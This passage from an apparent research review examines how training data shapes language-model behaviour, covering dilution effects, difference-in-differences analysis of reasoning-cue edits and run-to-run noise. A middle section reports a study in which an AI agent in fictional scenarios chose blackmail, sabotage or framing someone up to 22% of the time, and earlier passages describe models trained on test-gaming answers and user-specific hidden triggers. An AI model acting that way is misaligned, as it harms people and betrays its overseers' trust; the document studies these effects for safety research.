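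The effect of one group of examples can depend heavily on what else is in the data, although deletion experiments usually treat each group as having an effect of its own. In the dilution study by Clarke and colleagues, described earlier, number lists did not teach a model to answer one user in German until the researchers added similar lists written for other users. They found the same thing in cases where the trait did not come from another model.

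One of these used bird names. Earlier work had shown that training on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book can make a model answer like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird from a user called Michael, each answered with an obsolete name. Only 8% of the model's answers to Michael on other subjects then sounded like they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use today, the figure rose to 72%, but it stayed low for other users.

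An image classifier showed a similar pattern, as did a model trained on answers that game a grading test. Each of that model's training sets had 970 examples. Under the instruction used in training, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when all the examples gamed the test, compared with 15.7% when only 20% did and the rest were ordinary answers. Extra training can't explain this rise, because the runs were equally long.

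Their regression model gives a formula for the share of the trait that reaches new prompts containing the trigger. With n_p examples that carry the trait and n_c that don't, it is

share = 1 / [1 + k/n_p + k/(m + q·n_c)]

Here q measures how closely the two kinds of example match, from 0 to 1. The constants k and m describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the trigger and to the task, respectively. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with k = 1,500 and m = 50. With 5,000 examples that carry the trait and no other examples, the share is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples reduces the last term to almost zero, and the share rises to 76%. Unrelated examples have q = 0, so adding them doesn't change the share.

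The formula also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size, the effect is largest when only some of the examples carry the trait. In the German experiment with 30,000 examples, the model answered in German 59% of the time when 30% of the examples carried the trait, and never when none or all of them did. The formula does not account for the behaviour of another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the trait without any contrasting examples once it had about 50,000 that carried it.

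This complicates tracing a behaviour by deletion. If a researcher deleted the 20,000 modern bird names, the 19th-century answers would nearly disappear. By the definition of an effect used here, the modern names are therefore a cause of the behaviour, although nothing in them resembles it. A filter that checks examples one at a time would find nothing to flag in them, and might well pass the 600 obsolete names too if someone tested those separately.

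### The same decision with different reasons

What a model learns from a response also depends on more than the decision it describes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could further its goals by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model took such actions 22% of the time.

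The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses using extra instructions, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant made the same decision but reasoned more about its values. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

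Three million tokens of a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, matched the results of 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour.

To find out what made the advice data effective, Kutasov and colleagues left out steps in producing it. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full process. Leaving out the prompt revision raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

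Here too, the response matters more than the prompt, but it is hard to tell which property of the response produces the effect. Kutasov and colleagues think it is the explanation of why an action is right. But rewriting the responses using the constitution could also have changed the advice itself, its tone or its level of detail. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and add or remove only the reasons.

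They also asked why the model had misbehaved. Some of its training might have rewarded such behaviour, but they decided that a gap in the training was the more likely cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools. They suggested that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI.

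Several results support this explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though this material did not target the test scenarios. Further reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour, so this kind of training is less likely to have been the source. If the explanation is correct, searching the fine-tuning data could not have found the cause, because the problem was that relevant examples were missing.

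## Judging whether the data caused the change

A retraining experiment measures the total effect of an edit, which can include changes unrelated to the hypothesis. Some of the measured difference may also be chance. The "chicken" experiment has both problems, because accuracy also rose without any cue, and Wang and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the data. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their three Olmo-3-7B models on MATH-500.

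| Opening | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| "Alright" | 30.9 | 37.8 | 40.1 |

### Subtracting the change in the baseline

Accuracy with "Chicken" rose by 34.8 points from the base mix to the rename mix, but accuracy with no cue rose by 9.5. Relative to no cue, "Chicken" went from 11.4 points worse to 13.9 points better:

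(37.2 − 23.3) − (2.4 − 13.8) = 13.9 + 11.4 = 25.3 points

Economists call this calculation a difference-in-differences. If one region raises its minimum wage and its neighbour doesn't, they subtract the neighbour's change in employment from the region's own. They have to assume parallel trends, which means that the treated group would have changed as much as the comparison group without the treatment (*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, a 2024 textbook).

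For "Chicken", this means a general change in the model would have raised accuracy by the same 9.5 points with the word as without it, from 2.4% to 11.9%. That is doubtful, because the base-mix model responds to "Chicken" by inventing problems about nuggets, and getting better at mathematics would not help it much with the problem it was given. If accuracy with "Chicken" had risen in proportion to the baseline, it would have reached only 4.1%, and the effect specific to the word would be 33.1 points, so 25.3 points is the more cautious estimate.

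Apart from noise, the raw gain of 34.8 points is the edit's whole effect, through any mechanism, on answers that open with "Chicken". This interpretation doesn't require parallel trends. The difference-in-differences estimates only how much of the gain is specific to that word.

Lesci and colleagues use the same design to estimate memorisation without a second training run. They measure how a model's predictions of a batch of text change after it trains on that batch, and compare this with the change for held-out text over the same steps. They also have to assume that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. A retraining experiment satisfies this assumption automatically because both runs start from the same checkpoint.

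On the redirect mix, the advantage of "Okay" over no cue fell from 18.1 points to −26.5, a difference-in-differences of −44.6. This assumes that "Okay" would otherwise have risen with the baseline to 44.8%, which is hard to believe because no opening in the table scores above 40.2% on that mix. Starting instead from the rename mix, which differs from the redirect mix only in the relabelled questions, gives a difference of −41.5. This is the better estimate because the baseline moved by only 3.4 points between those two mixes.

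The instruction experiment needs a stronger assumption. After the edit, accuracy rose by 10.1 points with "Think duck duck goose" and by 2.7 with "Think step by step", a difference of 7.4. But the edit also removed "step by step" from the data, so 7.4 points is the gain specific to the new phrase only if the removal did not lower accuracy with the old one. If the removal lowered it by 3 points, the general rise was 5.7 points and the gain specific to the new phrase was 4.4. The same subtraction gives 8.1 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on HumanEval, with the same weakness. A neutral instruction, which the experiment lacks, would give a better comparison.

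### Using cues that the edit left alone

Accuracy without a cue is also an imperfect comparison, because the model then generates its own opening, which the edit can change. After a blank line, the redirect-mix model opens with "Chicken" 19% of the time, so some of its no-cue answers benefit from the new cue. Subtracting no-cue accuracy therefore removes part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

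"Hmm" and "Alright" avoid this problem. Both words elicit reasoning, the researchers supplied them in the same way, and the edits to "okay" did not change either word. From the base mix to the redirect mix, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 40.2% with "Hmm" and from 30.9% to 40.1% with "Alright". If "Okay" would have risen as much without the edits, it would have reached 41–42%, a believable score for a cue on that mix. The loss specific to "Okay" is then 41.5 points against "Hmm" and 40.9 against "Alright".

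For "Chicken" on the rename mix, the same method gives 27.7 and 27.9 points, slightly more than the 25.3 points measured against no cue. The choice of comparison therefore has little effect on the main result.

Comparison with words left in the data matters more for smaller effects. After "okay" was removed from the data, the advantage of "Okay" over no cue fell by 3.1 points. The advantage of "Hmm" fell by 2.4 points and that of "Alright" by 2.6, although both words were still in the data. Compared with those drops, deleting "okay" weakened the cue by less than one point.

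The edit could also affect these comparison cues, because the model may treat "Okay", "Hmm" and "Alright" as one group. Comparing "Hmm" with "Alright" would not reveal this, since the edit would probably affect both in the same way.

### The unexplained rise in the baseline

Wang and colleagues don't know why accuracy without a cue rose. The edited models more often begin with a worked solution, but some arithmetic suggests this accounts for little of the rise.

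| No-cue answers | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that begin with a solution | 31% | 40% | 54% |
| Accuracy when they do | 20% | 29% | 38% |
| Accuracy when they don't | 11% | 19% | 14% |

If only the share had changed between the base mix and the rename mix, accuracy would have been

0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 11% = 14.6%

This is less than one point above the base mix's 13.8%. Nearly all of the rise came from better results within each group. The groups are broad, though, so a shift from one kind of solution opening to another within a group could still have contributed.

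Results with a second prompt, which asks for the answer in a box, count against the alternative explanation that the edited model became better at mathematics. With that prompt, accuracy without a cue fell from 19.6% to 13.3% after the same edit. The next table gives the changes in points on MATH-500 for each experiment in which a new word replaced an old one.

| Model and new word | Change with the new word | Change with no cue | Difference-in-differences |
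|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, "Chicken" | +34.8 | +9.5 | +25.3 |
| The same models, boxed-answer prompt | +28.0 | −6.3 | +34.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B, "Chicken", 100 billion tokens | +58.7 | +11.5 | +47.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, "Duck" | +30.7 | +8.5 | +22.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, "Chicken", 0.55% traces | +10.6 | +0.5 | +10.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B, "Chicken", 10% traces | +24.4 | −0.8 | +25.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B, "Duck", 10% traces | +11.2 | −2.9 | +14.1 |

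The baseline hardly moved in SmolLM3-3B, where the edits changed only openings inside the reasoning traces. In Olmo-3-7B, where the edits changed the words everywhere, the rise may come from removing conversational uses of "okay" and "alright", but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The improvement could also be due to chance. All the 10-billion-token edits to Olmo are compared with the same unedited run. If that run happened to score low without a cue, every edited model would appear to have improved, and the "Duck" result would not independently confirm the "Chicken" one. Chance is less likely to be the full explanation because the full-length experiment used the developers' own checkpoint for comparison, and the score without a cue was also higher after that edit, by 11.5 points. A second unedited run with a different data order would test this directly and cost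 roughly $800 by the earlier estimate.

### Noise between training runs

The uncertainties that usually accompany these scores don't help with that question. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem, scored the benchmark 32 times, and reported the standard deviation of those scores. For the four scores behind the 25.3 points, the standard deviations are 0.5, 1.5, 1.3 and 2.8. Treating the 32 scores as independent, the standard error of the difference-in-differences on these 500 problems is

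√[(0.5² + 1.5² + 1.3² + 2.8²) / 32] ≈ 0.6 points

That looks very precise, but it covers only the randomness of sampling answers from models that already exist. If σ_train is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_sample the standard deviation between rounds of sampling, the variance of a score averaged over k rounds is

variance = σ²_train + σ²_sample / k

More answers reduce only the second term. With one run per version of the data, there is no way to estimate the first.

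The cue study's runs share a starting checkpoint, a data order and a random seed. This removes some of the noise, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on groups of five small models trained with different sources of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances from the two sources added, the first figure would be about √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. Apparently either source is enough to produce most of the variation, because small differences early in training grow. An edit to the data is also a small difference, so it can change how a run develops for reasons unrelated to the edit's content.

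Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same state, on the same data in the same order. They attribute the differences to distributing the work across several chips. They therefore ran every condition, including the unedited one, three or five times and reported the standard deviation across runs, which reached 6.5 points for one set of exam questions.

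On MMLU, the smaller model's score fell 13.8 points after the BM25 edit, far more than it varied between runs. It fell only 3.8 points after the dense-retrieval edit, and the standard deviation across the three edited runs was 2.8 points. With so few runs, that smaller drop could easily be noise.

Repeating a run with the same seed shows whether an effect in this particular model exceeds hardware noise. Repeating it with new seeds, which change the order of the documents, shows whether the edit would have a similar effect in a typical training run.

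Changing only the random seed can change a model's scores substantially. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even with the data order fixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same test. They had spent several weeks building new training sets to improve that score, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than this 7.7-point spread.

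The low run lost about 20 points on logic problems and often failed to give its answer in the requested format, rather than being slightly worse at everything. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the noise may come from a failure that affects roughly one run in three. An experiment with only one run per condition has no safeguard against such a failure.

They also give a formula for the number of seeds n that each version of the data needs. To detect an effect of Δ points with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level,

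n ≥ 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Nobody has measured σ for reasoning cues, but their own value of 4.4 points will do for illustration. An effect of 7.4 points, the estimate for "duck duck goose", would need about eight runs on each version of the data. An effect of 3.1 points, the apparent weakening of "Okay" after its deletion, would need more than 40. For the 25.3 points of "Chicken", the formula gives a number below one. A single run can't be enough to measure the noise, but noise of this size could hardly produce such an effect.

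*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows the same contrast in practice. It studies the benefit of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, and repeats one comparison with three seeds. The large gains appeared with all three seeds. A small effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

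When repeated runs would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints of one run, which needs no additional training. The cue study's SmolLM3 checkpoints would allow at least a rough version of this. But neighbouring checkpoints share almost all their training, so this method would probably miss an occasional failure like the one in the Greek experiment.

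### A single passage, measured twice

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) has the most careful control of training noise so far. It measured what a language model retains from reading one passage once. Speck and Shepard trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, for 9,536 steps. At step 200, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch with one containing a 194-token passage.

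There were four conditions, each run with the same eight seeds. In three of them, the batch was edited to include a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer, a passage about an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, or a passage of random characters. The fourth used the original batch. Speck and Shepard call the unedited model the twin of the three edited models with the same seed.

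Until the edit, all four models with the same seed had identical weights, bit for bit. The researchers confirmed this at step 199 by computing a hash of each model's weights, a short fingerprint that would change if even one bit did. They also made the rest of the training deterministic, so repeating a run would give exactly the same model. Any later difference between models with the same seed must therefore come from the edit.

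To measure learning, they compared the model trained on a passage with the model from the same seed trained on the other passage, which cancels whatever the two models have in common. Fifty steps after the edit, the model trained on the passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.039 nats (natural-log units) per token for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol. A difference of 0.04 nats means giving each correct token about 4% more probability on average. The gain was small, but it appeared in all eight seeds for both passages.

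By the end of training, the measured differences were +0.0095 nats for Harrington (p = 0.25) and −0.0093 for Nicol (p = 0.71), neither distinguishable from zero. To interpret such a result, one needs the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true effect that the experiment would have a good chance of detecting, conventionally 80%. For eight pairs whose differences have standard deviation s, it is approximately

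(2.36 + 0.90) × s / √8 ≈ 1.15 s

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of finding significant at the 5% level. At the end of training, it was 0.025 nats for Harrington and 0.079 for Nicol. If Harrington's early gain of 0.039 had lasted, the experiment would very probably have detected it. Nicol's early gain of 0.044 is well below 0.079, so it could have persisted undetected. The evidence that the model forgot the passage is therefore good for Harrington but weak for Nicol.

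The conclusion depends on when the model is tested. After fifty steps, the passage clearly affected what the model could predict, but a test of only the finished model would have shown no effect. These measurements were also exploratory. In the comparison they had preregistered, Speck and Shepard looked for a difference in how the real and invented passages changed the weights, and detected none.

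The choice of comparison model also mattered, because an edited model and its twin differ in more than the passage. The edit replaced the whole 1,024-token sequence around it. At the end of training, one group of edited models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never been trained on. Anyone who used the twin as the baseline could have mistaken a general effect of the replacement for memorization of the passage. Comparing two models with equally large edits avoids this problem.

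The weights were even less informative. By the end of training, an edited model was 44% as far from its twin as two models with different seeds were from each other. The distance was much the same whether the sequence had contained prose or random characters, and most of it built up long after the fifty-step measurement. This directly shows that a shared seed does not keep two runs close together once their data differ at all.

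The timing is less of a problem in the cue study, because the edited words keep appearing until the end of the training run. In the longer training run, the effect specific to "Chicken" was larger, at 47.2 points. But Wang and colleagues tested that model before the stage that teaches Olmo to handle long documents, and before any post-training. In those later stages, nearly every "chicken" would again refer to a bird or a meal, and we don't know how long the cue would keep working.

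### A checklist, applied to "chicken"

Seven checks cover most of the ways a retraining experiment can mislead. The "chicken" experiment does well on several, but its main weaknesses are that it has no matched random edit and no repeated runs.

1. Make a random edit of the same size. If changing as many unrelated words has the same effect, the hypothesis is wrong. This evidence is missing. The closest thing to it is the "duck" edit in Olmo, after which accuracy also rose by about 5 points with "Okay" and "Hmm", but that edit changed the openings of reasoning traces too. A proper control would take a word about as common as "okay" that doesn't introduce reasoning and replace it with "chicken". "Chicken" should then remain useless as a cue, and the result would also show whether the no-cue baseline rises after any edit.

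2. Measure a cue that the edit leaves alone. The experiment passes this check with two such cues, "Hmm" and "Alright". They show that the rise with "Chicken" is about 28 points larger than the general rise among reasoning cues.

3. Repeat the training with several seeds. The researchers ran each version once, so the size of the effect has no proper margin of error. The related experiments partly make up for this. Each time a new word replaced an old one, the difference-in-differences was positive, across two words, two models and two lengths of training. Some of these comparisons share an unedited run, and none is an exact repeat, but together they make it very unlikely that chance produced the direction of the effect.

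4. Report how much of the data changed. The SmolLM3 experiment passes, with 1,495 edited places in about 1.7 million documents. Such a small edit is unlikely to have changed the model's general ability much, and the flat baseline agrees. For Olmo, where the edit covered every "okay" in the data, the researchers give no count. They also don't report how far the edit shifted word frequencies, a side effect that Nadkarni and colleagues warn can confound large edits.

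5. Try a second model. The edit worked in SmolLM3-3B, which has different developers and different training data. Both models learned from synthetic reasoning traces with very uniform openings, however, and Wang and colleagues caution that cues may be unusually strong in such models. A model whose reasoning data begin in many different ways would be a harder test.

6. Test other tasks. For Olmo, the difference-in-differences for "Chicken" is 40.7 points on GSM8K, 11.0 on AMC 23, 6.6 on OlympiadBench and 20.0 on HumanEval. The AIME scores are too close to zero to be informative. The programming result is less impressive than it looks, since most of it comes from "Chicken" no longer doing harm. With the boxed-answer prompt, "Chicken" gained 15.3 points on HumanEval relative to no cue, partly because the no-cue score fell from 34.7% to 26.3%. The edited model with "Chicken" scored 30.8%, which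 is still below the unedited model without any cue. Nobody has tested whether "Chicken" also took over the effect of "Okay" on refusals.

7. Check the word's ordinary uses. The experiment passes in part, since "chicken" changed mainly where "okay" might have stood. But the researchers looked at one continuation per context, which is enough to find a large change but not a subtle one. In the redirect-mix model, for example, "A chicken is a" leads to a remark that ducks are birds too, and then to adding up the number of some animal. That may be a trace of the new association with mathematics, or just an odd continuation. Comparing the models' losses on a few thousand ordinary passages about chickens would be a better test, and it would need no further training.
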